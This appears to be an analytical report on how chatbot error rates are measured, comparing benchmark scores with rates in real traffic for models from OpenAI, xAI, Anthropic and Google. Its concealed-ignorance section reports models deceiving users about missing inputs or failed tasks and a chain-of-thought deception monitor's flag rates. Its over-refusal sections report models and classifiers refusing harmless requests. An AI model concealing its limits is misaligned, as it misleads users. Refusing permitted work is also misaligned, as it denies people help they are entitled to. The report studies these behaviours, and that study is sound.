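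A random audit may intrude on the privacy of users who never complained. Someone who clicks thumbs-down might expect an employee to look at the conversation, but someone who asked about a divorce and gave no feedback might not. Each user's chance of selection is tiny in a service with millions of users, and a company can restrict access to a few trained staff. Removing personal details would protect the user further, but could leave the experts unable to check the answer.

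### Oversampling rare cases

Auditors can find rare errors with less work if they check suspicious replies more often than others, as long as they know each reply's chance of being checked. Suppose a cheap model sorts a million replies into 10,000 that look likely to contain an invented reference and 990,000 that do not. Experts check 1,000 random replies from each group and find 300 invented references in the suspicious group and one in the other.

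Each suspicious reply they checked represents 10 replies, and each other reply they checked represents 990. They found 300 cases among the suspicious replies and 1 among the others, so the estimated total is 300 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 3,990, or about 0.4% of replies. A simple random sample of 2,000 replies would have contained only about 8 cases.

If the experts had checked only suspicious replies, they would have estimated 3,000 cases and missed a quarter of the total. But the estimate for the other group depends on the single case they found there. If they had found none, the overall estimate would have been 0.30%, and if they had found two, 0.50%. If the true rates in the two groups are 30% and 0.1%, 2,000 checks give the most precise overall estimate when about 255 are of suspicious replies and 1,745 are of the rest. The experts would then find only about 78 cases, so developers have to decide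 whether they mainly want examples to study or an accurate rate.

The effective sample size is a poor guide to the precision of this design. The formula gives about 1,020 for the 2,000 replies, but the estimate is as precise as one from about 4,000 replies chosen at random. The formula does not apply here because the weights are closely related to the errors.

The estimate can be unbiased even if the model that sorts the replies is inaccurate. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*, a risk score makes some items more likely to be sampled but is never used as a label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) likewise uses a language model's reported confidence to divide its answers into groups, then audits a random sample from each. An overconfident model would make the groups less useful, but the random selection within them would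 still give a valid estimate.

Some samples that favour rare cases can't be corrected this way. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company whose internal requests, about 100,000 a month, mostly follow a few templates. To get more variety, its sampler takes requests from each template in proportion to the square root of the template's count, so a template with 10,000 requests contributes 10 times as many as one with 100, instead of 100 times as many. Weights could reverse this. But within each template, the sampler picks requests that differ from one another as much as possible, and no simple weight would reverse that choice.

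Oversampling also has limits when errors are extremely rare. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million simulated ones. They propose skewing the sample towards likely failures and then correcting for the bias. This requires knowing roughly which kinds of conversation are likely to fail.

Oversampling saves expert time but requires a model to process every reply in the pool, including those that no person will read. If the model treats medical or legal questions as risky, a larger share of the conversations that experts read will also be about sensitive subjects.

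### Asking a random group of users

A company can also choose answers at random and ask the users who received them whether the answers were correct. Unlike with a permanent thumbs-down button, the company knows whom it asked and can count those who did not reply.

People can still ignore the question. Suppose the company asks 10,000 users, 3,000 reply, and 600 of them report an error. The error rate is 20% among those who replied, but for the whole group it could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others had an error, to 76%, if all of them did. The 20% could be far from the rate for everyone because, as *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) points out, people with extreme experiences may be more likely to respond.

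A second request can narrow the range. If the company offers payment to a random 500 of the 7,000 who did not reply, and 400 accept, only 14% of the original group remains unrepresented. If 8% of the 400 report an error, the bounds become about 10% and 24%, before allowing for sampling error.

Weighting respondents by age or education may not be enough to make their ratings representative. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines how to correct ratings when both the raters and the material they rate differ from those of interest. In its data, differences in the material mattered more than differences in the raters. A company would therefore need to check that respondents and non-respondents asked similar questions, as well as that they were similar people.

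This design takes little expert time, and no employee has to read a conversation to count the ratings. Users do the rating, and they may get annoyed if the company asks too often. Many also cannot tell whether an answer is correct when they first read it. Asking a week later would give them time to act on the answer, but more of them would have forgotten it. To estimate how many errors users miss, the company would still need experts to check a random subset of the answers, including ones that users rated as correct. It would also need those users' permission to read the conversations.

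## Factual errors: test scores beside rates in traffic

Finding out how well a test predicts errors in real use requires measuring the same models on the test and in real use, and developers seldom publish both results. OpenAI published both for four models when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. o3 and its successor gpt-5-thinking reason before they reply, while GPT-4o and its successor gpt-5-main reply straight away.

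The test was SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the models had no web access. For the other measurement, OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, turned web browsing on, and had a grader model look for false claims. People agreed with this grader 75% of the time. OpenAI had not yet released the two GPT-5 models, so the answers it measured from them were not ones that users had received.

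| Model | Wrong answers on SimpleQA, no browsing | False claims on ChatGPT prompts, browsing on | Responses with a major error, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

SimpleQA is a poor guide to the level of error in ChatGPT traffic. Its error rates are 4 to 9 times the share of false claims on ChatGPT prompts, and the gap varies too much between models to correct for. For o3, the traffic rate was 28% of the SimpleQA rate. Applying the same percentage to gpt-5-thinking would predict that 11% of its claims are false, more than twice the 4.5% that OpenAI found.

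SimpleQA correctly shows that both successors make fewer factual errors, but it greatly understates the improvement on ChatGPT prompts. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 13%, false claims on ChatGPT prompts by 65%, and responses with a major error by 78%. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the falls were 10%, 26% and 44%.

The ranking also changes. On SimpleQA, o3 was one point ahead of gpt-5-main, but gpt-5-main made fewer false claims on ChatGPT prompts. This is weak evidence against the test, because one point on 4,326 questions is within the margin of error (about 2 points). The comparison between o3 and GPT-4o is stronger evidence. On SimpleQA, o3 was six points ahead, which is far too much to be chance. On ChatGPT prompts, the two models made false claims about equally often, and slightly more of o3's responses contained a major error. That last difference could be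 chance, because OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used. With 1,000 prompts, for example, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points.

### What the question filter did to SimpleQA

SimpleQA's error rates are high partly because its question writers tried each question on four OpenAI models and had to replace it if all four answered correctly.

A filter like this can raise the error rate a lot. Suppose the writers draft equal numbers of easy questions, which any model gets wrong 5% of the time, and hard ones, which any model gets wrong 60% of the time. A model would get 32.5% of all the drafts wrong. If the four models err independently, at least one of them fails on 19% of the easy questions and 97% of the hard ones. Hard questions therefore make up 84% of the finished test, and a fifth model of the same ability gets 51% of it wrong.

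The filter may also understate GPT-4o's performance relative to the newer models. Wei and colleagues published SimpleQA in 2024, before OpenAI released o3 or GPT-5, so GPT-4o is the only model in the table that could have been among the four whose failures decided which questions stayed.

SimpleQA also requires answers that do not change over time, as Fan and colleagues point out. That makes the test easier to grade, but it leaves out train fares, football results and the name of the current minister, which people often ask about.

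In ordinary use, by contrast, much of a reply may be common knowledge, even when the user wants information. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), which announces a chatbot model from Elon Musk's company, includes a sample request for the best places to visit in San Francisco. The reply mentions that pedestrians can cross the Golden Gate Bridge for free, a fact that will have appeared many times in a model's training data. A reply can contain dozens of such claims and only one detail that is hard to get right.

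### What browsing changes

The SimpleQA results and the traffic results also differ in whether the models could search the web. OpenAI ran two other public tests with and without search, which helps show how much it matters. LongFact's questions, written by a language model, ask for detailed answers about concepts or specific "objects" such as people and places. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. For both, OpenAI reported the share of claims that were false. The table combines OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* with its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which does not include the two models that reply without reasoning. The table also includes o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

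| Model | LongFact, concepts: off / on | LongFact, objects: off / on | FActScore: off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9% / 5.1% | 24.2% / 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% / 3.1% | 9.6% / 4.1% | 37.7% / 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% / – | 1.3% / – | 6.9% / – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% / – | 1.1% / – | 5.6% / – |

Browsing cut false claims in the biographies by about three quarters for both gpt-5-thinking and o3. On questions about concepts, it cut them by only 36% for gpt-5-thinking and 24% for o3, and o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing. This makes sense if a model's training covers most of what it needs to explain a well-known concept, but it has to look up where a particular person studied.

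Browsing can also change which model is better. In the biographies, o4-mini made over 50% more false claims than o3 without browsing, but about 10% fewer with it. A small model can apparently make up for knowing less by searching, so a test without browsing may be a poor guide to how two models compare in a product that has it.

The effect on SimpleQA is larger still. Fan and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking answered 95.1% of the questions correctly with web search, so it got at most 4.9% wrong, compared with 40% without search. References to academic papers are similarly hard to recall. One researcher found that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong when it had no internet access, half as many as GPT-4o, according to a report in *Nature* quoted by Human Progress.

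So browsing alone brings gpt-5-thinking's error rate on SimpleQA down to about the level of its false claims on ChatGPT prompts (4.5%). But browsing explains much less of the 35.5-point gap if we change the questions first. If browsing makes the same proportional difference on ChatGPT prompts as on LongFact's concepts, gpt-5-thinking's rate of false claims on those prompts without browsing would be about 7%. If the difference is as large as on FActScore, the rate would be about 17%. Moving from SimpleQA's questions to users' prompts would then account for 23 to 33 points of the gap, and browsing for 3 to 12.

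Both calculations are correct. Browsing helps most with obscure questions, and SimpleQA's questions were selected to be obscure, so the two causes overlap and there is no unique way to divide the gap between them.

OpenAI's figures for later models give some indication of how much browsing matters on users' own prompts. OpenAI also measured GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that quotes the news site Mashable, gives hallucination rates for three successive "Thinking" models and says GPT-5.2's rate is lower with browsing. Aigazine, a news site, reports the share of responses with at least one major error, but not whether browsing was on.

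| Model | Hallucination rate in the blog post | Responses with a major error in Aigazine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

The two columns probably show the same measure without and with browsing, though neither source confirms this. If so, browsing cut the error rate by 57%, 31% and 47%, and it changed the order of the models again, because GPT-5.1 does better than GPT-5 in the first column and worse in the second.

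### Why o3 looked better on SimpleQA

Browsing does not explain why o3 did so much worse relative to GPT-4o on ChatGPT prompts than on SimpleQA. With browsing off, o3 did better than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, which asks for short answers, but worse on the biographies, which call for long ones. In the biographies, 24.2% of o3's claims were false, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's.

One possible reason is that o3 included specific details in its long answers that it could not reliably get right. SimpleQA can't detect this, because each question requires a single fact and the test grades only that fact. OpenAI also says that it trained GPT-5 with a particular focus on reducing hallucination when the models reason about complex, open-ended questions. This would explain why gpt-5-thinking improved on o3 so much in long answers but so little on SimpleQA.

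The open-ended tests instead overstated the improvement in traffic. With browsing on, false claims fell by 82% to 84% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking on LongFact and FActScore, compared with 65% on ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI also reports an eightfold fall in hallucinations, or about 88%, on a set of difficult health conversations that at least two doctors had validated. Estimates of the improvement in traffic based on tests alone could have ranged from 13% to 88%, depending on the test.

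LongFact and FActScore also understate error rates in real use. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking made false claims at a rate of 0.7% to 1.0% on these tests and 4.5% on ChatGPT prompts. For o3, the rates were 4.5% to 5.7% on the tests and 12.7% on the prompts. Fan and colleagues note that tests like LongFact tend to cover topics that are well documented on the web. Users also ask about topics that few people have written about. Grading may explain part of the difference too, because OpenAI describes different procedures for the public tests and the ChatGPT prompts.

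### Counting claims and counting responses

SimpleQA grades only one claim in each answer. Suppose a user asks when a small bridge opened, and the model correctly names the river, the town and the building material but gives the wrong year. SimpleQA would mark the whole answer wrong, an error rate of 100%, although only one of the four claims is wrong, an error rate of 25%. This difference in counting must explain some of the gap between 40% and 4.5%, though nobody has measured how much.

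The two measurements still differ when both count responses instead of claims, because OpenAI's response figures include only major errors. In its launch announcement for GPT-5, OpenAI says the model's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and about 80% less likely than o3's when GPT-5 was reasoning. These figures appear to be the system card's 44% and 78%, rounded up and without the word "major".

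Responses with a major error fell by more than false claims did, partly because gpt-5-thinking made fewer claims per response. OpenAI reports 7.2 correct claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3. Combined with the error rates, this implies about 34 false claims per 100 responses from gpt-5-thinking and about 112 from o3, a fall of 70%, compared with 65% per claim. The rest of the difference arose because there was one response with a major error for every 7 false claims from gpt-5-thinking, and one for every 5 from o3. Either a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major or its errors were more concentrated in a few responses.

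Shorter answers made more difference for gpt-5-main. It made about 6.5 claims per response, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o, so its rate of false claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's as a share of all claims but 38% lower per response.

### xAI's paired figures for Grok 4.1

xAI has published a comparison in which the test and the traffic sample match more closely. For Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, it checked answers to real information-seeking questions from its users and to FActScore's 500 biography questions. Both times the model could search the web and replied without reasoning first. VentureBeat reports the results:

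| Model | False claims, users' questions | False claims, FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 12.09% | 9.89% |
| Grok 4.1 | 4.22% | 2.97% |
| Fall | 65% | 70% |

The test comes fairly close to real use here. It understates the error rate by about 20% for the older model and 30% for the newer one, and it shows nearly the same improvement between them as the users' questions do. Using the same product setting for the test and the users' questions probably helped, as did excluding requests with few facts to check, such as those for stories or code. But this is one pair of models from one company, and OpenAI's FActScore results were further apart even with browsing on, so the close match may be partly luck.

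Grok 4.1's 4.22% and gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% measure different things. xAI included only information-seeking questions, while OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations in general. xAI also stratified its sample, drawing questions separately from several groups, but did not say what the groups were or whether it weighted them by their share of traffic.

The companies may also have averaged differently. xAI calculated the percentage of false claims in each response and then averaged those percentages, so every response counted equally. OpenAI describes its rate simply as a percentage of factual claims, which suggests that it pooled the claims from all responses. If one response has 1 false claim out of 2 and another has none out of 18, xAI's method gives 25% and pooling gives 5%.

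Some kinds of factual error can become more common even when the overall rate of false claims falls. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) omits the traffic figures but reports a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned first and 23% when it did not. This test compares Grok 4.1 with Grok 4, not Grok 4 Fast, so its results do not contradict the traffic figures. But a user who arrives with a false belief might have been better off with Grok 4, and an average over all information-seeking questions would not show that.

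### AA-Omniscience and the meaning of an 86% hallucination rate

For most recent models, outsiders have only test results. One of the best-known tests is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions, derived from academic and industry sources, cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business.

On this test, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly, the best result at its release in April 2026, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. The Decoder, a technology news site, compared this with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The figure is easy to misread. The Artificial Analysis page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

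wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. GPT-5.5 failed to give a correct answer to 43% of the questions, and 86% of 43% is 37%, so it gave wrong answers to 37% of the whole test. On SimpleQA, by contrast, OpenAI reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. Converting the scores shows how much the definition matters:

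| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, SimpleQA | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking, SimpleQA | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

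(For the last two models, the shares come from the published scores, in which a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%.)

The rate by this definition measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. It doesn't measure how often a user gets a false answer, because that also depends on how much the model knows. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 70% gets 42% of all the test questions wrong. That is a larger share than GPT-5.5 gets wrong, although GPT-5.5 has a hallucination rate of 86%.

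The two newest rows also show that a hard test doesn't always produce a high rate of wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but it gives about a quarter as many wrong answers because it abstains much more often. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. According to The Decoder, 22% was still a record low at the time of Grok 4.20.

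Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed. SimpleQA's filter has the same effect, which is another reason not to read a test score as a rate in traffic. Artificial Analysis also found that 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones (an average difference of 0.2 points), so developers do not seem to have raised their scores by training on the published ones.

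### Recent models without a published traffic rate

OpenAI's factuality results for GPT-5.5 do not include a traffic rate to compare with the model's 37%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports hallucination only on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. According to the card, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, and its responses contained an error 3% less often. If the first figure is meant literally, at most 81% of the older model's claims were correct, because a share cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI may have meant that GPT-5.5 made 23% fewer false claims. Under either reading, the figures compare two models on unusually difficult conversations, so they cannot confirm or contradict the AA-Omniscience result.

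OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also reports hallucination results only for user-flagged conversations, and warns against treating the error rates as production rates. It adds a second measure, which is how often the new model repeats the specific error that the user reported. Astra does so much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that replaced the reported error with a different one would also do well on this measure.

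*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview on several fixed sets of questions. The model answered 70.2% correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Google's version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. On 100Q-Hard, it answered 60.1% correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. These figures, like the Claude Fable 5.1 score in the table above, are test results, not rates for Claude's traffic.

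The GPT-5 comparison is therefore still unusual in giving percentages from both tests and traffic for several models. Its models are more than a year old, and rates on tests such as AA-Omniscience have fallen since then, so it is unsafe to apply its figures to the chatbots of late 2026.

### Two readings of the gap

Tests can give higher or lower error rates than everyday use. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking was wrong two times in five, but fewer than one in twenty of its responses to ChatGPT prompts contained a major error. The SimpleQA result would badly mislead someone deciding whether to use the chatbot for recipes and emails. For both OpenAI and xAI, however, error rates were lower on FActScore than on users' prompts.

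The other interpretation is that the average error rate in everyday use can be low even when the rate is high on the hard questions where errors do harm. For gpt-5-thinking, prompts with a 40% error rate could account for up to 12% of traffic without raising the average above 4.8%.

The results for GPT-5.2 suggest that such groups exist. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of the claims in GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers to ChatGPT-like prompts were false. Fan and colleagues tested the same model, with web search, on conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, and found a hallucination rate of about 30%. Their standard is stricter, because they instructed models to cite sources and counted even a true claim as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. They also had another model write follow-up questions, so early mistakes could spread.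 These differences must account for some of the nearly fortyfold gap, but probably not all of it.

Lawyers and doctors do ask chatbots questions like these, and a mistake about a drug can matter more than a hundred mistakes about film trivia. An average that counts every claim equally cannot reflect this. But a question that a test maker finds difficult is not necessarily dangerous to get wrong. Many SimpleQA questions are about things like television schedules and old awards, where a wrong answer usually does little damage.

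The average error rate across all traffic is the right figure for estimating how many people receive false answers. Even a low average can mean many errors. If 4.8% of 10 million responses contain a major error, that is 480,000 responses. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know the error rate on medical questions, and a test of difficult medical questions is probably a better guide for that decision than the average. To relate the average to the rate on a particular subject, developers would have to publish traffic error rates by subject, along with each subject's share of traffic.

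Both readings also rest on traffic figures from the developers, which no outside auditor has confirmed. OpenAI chose the ChatGPT prompts and the grader, and has published neither the prompts nor the individual judgements. xAI has not published its users' questions. People outside the companies cannot repeat the traffic measurements, though they can buy access to a model and rerun SimpleQA.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false and that 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. Aigazine's figures for GPT-5 Thinking four months later are 1.1% and 7.3%, a fall of about three quarters in the share of false claims and a rise of about half in the share of responses with a major error. OpenAI may have used different prompts, a different grader, a new way of counting claims or an updated version of the model. Outsiders cannot tell which without the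 underlying data, so it is safer to compare models within one of these publications than to follow a model's traffic rate from one publication to the next.

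## Abstention, concealed ignorance and refusal in tests and in use

Besides giving false answers, a model can abstain, refuse or hide that it cannot answer, for instance by describing a picture it never received. Developers test for all three behaviours, but have published less about how often these occur in real use than about how often factual errors do.

### Abstention on tests

On SimpleQA, the small model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, while its predecessor, o4-mini, abstained on 1%. As a result, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers. OpenAI suggests that recognising their limits may be easier for small models. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply abstain, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answers are. But o4-mini is also small, so the difference between them probably comes mainly from training.

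Most of gpt-5-thinking-mini's abstentions were probably justified. It still answered almost as many questions correctly as o4-mini, so if the two models know about the same amount, abstaining reduced its correct answers by only about two per 100 questions.

The same tendency to abstain could have very different results in real use than in tests, because an abstention is correct only if the model did not know the answer. A model might, for example, abstain on 65% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong and 5% of those it would get right.

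| | Questions it would get wrong | Abstention rate | Justified abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 75% | 50% | 98% |
| Traffic | 5% | 8% | 41% |

In traffic, most of this model's abstentions would deprive users of a correct answer, although the test suggests that it abstains almost perfectly.

Some models abstain too much. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite results from a test called HalluLens, in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but declined to answer 57% of the answerable questions.

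AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain on questions they should not answer directly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made models abstain 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. OpenAI later reported that two of its reasoning models, o3 and gpt-5-thinking, abstained on 44% and 53% of the questions that called for abstention. A model that abstained on everything would score 100% on this measure, called recall, so it is informative only alongside the model's record on answerable questions.

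Recall cannot be converted into a rate for real use, because nobody knows how many users' questions call for an abstention. People seldom ask questions they know are unanswerable, but they do leave out information, like the dog owner who asks about a dose without giving the dog's weight. Even that question may not call for an abstention, because the weight may be in an earlier message or the owner may only want to know how to do the calculation.

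Models also differ in how they handle missing information. On HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for more context much less often than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 when the conversation already contained enough information and worse when something might be missing. The better model for patients therefore depends partly on how often patients leave out something important.

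### Abstention in real use

No developer appears to have published how often its chatbot abstains in real use. The closest available figure comes from *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which searched programming conversations in WildChat for phrases such as "I am unable to" and "I don't have access to". At least one such phrase appeared in 138 of 450 conversations (30.7%).

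That figure is not an estimate for all programming conversations, because the researchers' selection favoured those in which the model did not simply supply a program. The phrases cover both things a chatbot cannot do, such as opening a file, and things it does not know. The models' stated reasons were not always correct, so a user may have given up on a task that the chatbot could have done.

A developer could use a system like Clio to count abstentions in its own traffic. To find out whether those abstentions were correct, the developer would also have to learn whether the model could have answered, for example by making the model guess and checking the guess.

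Developers who rely on user ratings may discourage abstention. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions with answers from an AI system, some correct and some invented. For most participants, the system also sometimes said it was unable to answer. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with invented ones, and least satisfied when the system abstained, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

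When a system abstained only occasionally, participants were more satisfied if it explained why it could not answer, but explanations did not raise satisfaction when it abstained often. Participants also did not consider a system's other answers more accurate because it sometimes abstained. However, they were rating answers to questions from a published test, so false answers did not harm them. People who had acted on a false answer, such as a wrong dose, might respond differently.

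Test scores can discourage abstention too. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. If it guesses a date, it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and if it abstains, it scores nothing. A test that counts only correct answers therefore rewards guessing. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A chatbot should be surer than that before giving a drug dose, but could perhaps be less sure when suggesting which film a user is trying to remember.

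### Concealed ignorance

A model can also reply as though it can answer a question despite having evidence that it can't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem cannot be solved but do not tell the user. A test that records only the final answer would count such a reply as an ordinary error.

OpenAI has published measurements of this kind of behaviour in both tests and traffic. The tests put o3 and gpt-5-thinking in situations where an honest model would have to admit a problem. For traffic, OpenAI reports the share of responses that its chain-of-thought monitor flagged for deception.

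| Measurement | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception about a chart when the image is missing | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Deception when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Deception on coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Failure to abstain on AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| Responses flagged in representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

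All four tests and the traffic measurement show that gpt-5-thinking is more honest about its limits than o3, but none of the tests gives a good idea of how often the models are dishonest about their limits in real use. The rates on the three deception tests are 10 to 18 times the share flagged in traffic for o3, and 4 to 8 times for gpt-5-thinking.

The size of the improvement also varies by test. If gpt-5-thinking's flagged share had fallen from o3's in proportion to the test results, it would have been 0.5% based on the missing-image test, 1.7% based on the coding test and 4.0% based on AbstentionBench. The coding test's figure is the closest to the actual share.

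Deception rates are unsurprisingly higher in these tests than in ordinary use, because every test prompt contains a problem that users seldom present. If users forgot to attach an image in one conversation in 1,000, then at the rates in the table, those cases would add about 0.09 percentage points to o3's overall deception rate and 0.01 to gpt-5-thinking's. The large improvement on the missing-image test would then explain very little of the 2.7-point fall in the flagged share.

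OpenAI's training probably explains part of why the size of the improvement differs between tests. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. These included coding tasks with obstacles, broken tools and requests with something missing. The deception tests create the same situations, so the model may have learned to handle those better than others. AbstentionBench, which outside researchers designed, shows the smallest improvement, as this explanation would predict. But AbstentionBench measures something broader than deception, because a failure to abstain can also be an honest mistake.

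The traffic figure also includes false claims about completed actions and some minor cases, and the monitor makes mistakes. A 56% fall in flagged responses therefore does not mean that concealed ignorance fell by 56%.

Newer models still have this problem. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that monitoring during training found a number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had reached in its reasoning. Anthropic does not give a rate, and because these cases came from training, they do not show how often users receive such answers.

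### "Cannot" and "should not"

One way to distinguish abstentions from refusals is by the reason for declining. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) uses "cannot" for missing knowledge or abilities, such as being unable to process an image, and "should not" for rules against answering. It divides these reasons into 16 categories and notes that earlier work often considered only "should not".

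One reply can be both an abstention and a refusal. If a user asks for a stranger's home address, the model may not know it and may also have a rule against giving it. A grader who sees only "I can't help with that" cannot tell which reason applied.

Grading methods also differ in what they count as declining. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduces a tool for detecting refusals, counts a reply as a refusal if it helps with only part of a request and declines the rest. It does not count a reply that corrects a false assumption, such as one explaining that Captain America has no social security number because he is fictional. AbstentionBench treats a false premise as a reason to abstain, so the same reply could count as a success under AbstentionBench and as compliance under WildGuard.

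Searching for set phrases is a cheaper way to count refusals, but it works less well on newer models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a phrase search with judgements of what each reply did:

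| Model | Refusals by phrase search | Refusals as judged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

A search for refusal phrases made GPT-5 mini appear to refuse nearly five times as often as Opus 5, but it actually refused less than twice as often. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 refused in conversational language that the search missed.

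OpenAI's use of safe completions makes refusals even harder to count, because a newer model may give partial help where an older one would have refused completely. The refusal rate could then fall even if users received no more of the details they asked for.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

To measure over-refusal, researchers collect harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Every refusal counts as a mistake, so the grader only has to decide whether the model refused. The result depends on the test maker having correctly judged each request to be harmless. XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) are two well-known tests of this kind.

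Recent models refuse few requests in the older test sets. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals. These figures don't measure over-refusal in ordinary use, because few users' requests are designed to look dangerous.

On specialised subjects, refusal rates can be much higher. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%, while Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% of all the prompts, benign or not. The benign group contained only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so the two Claude percentages could change a lot with a different selection. *RefusalBench* also tested four alternative framings of the prompts, one of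 which raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 87%. A biologist could reasonably find Opus 4.7 unusable for some work even if it almost never refused anyone else.

A refusal may not come from the model. Some companies use a classifier, a separate program that blocks a request before the model sees it. In the *Door-in-the-Face Requests* tests, a classifier blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. The 11.5% in the table above is the model's refusal rate on the prompts that reached it. In total, about 21% of prompts were blocked or refused. Nearly two thirds of the blocked prompts came from sets that their makers had labelled harmless.

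Changes to a model and to its classifiers can affect refusals differently. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, that model's classifiers wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. They still block some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. A test of the model without its classifiers would miss those refusals.

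### Refusal rates in real conversations

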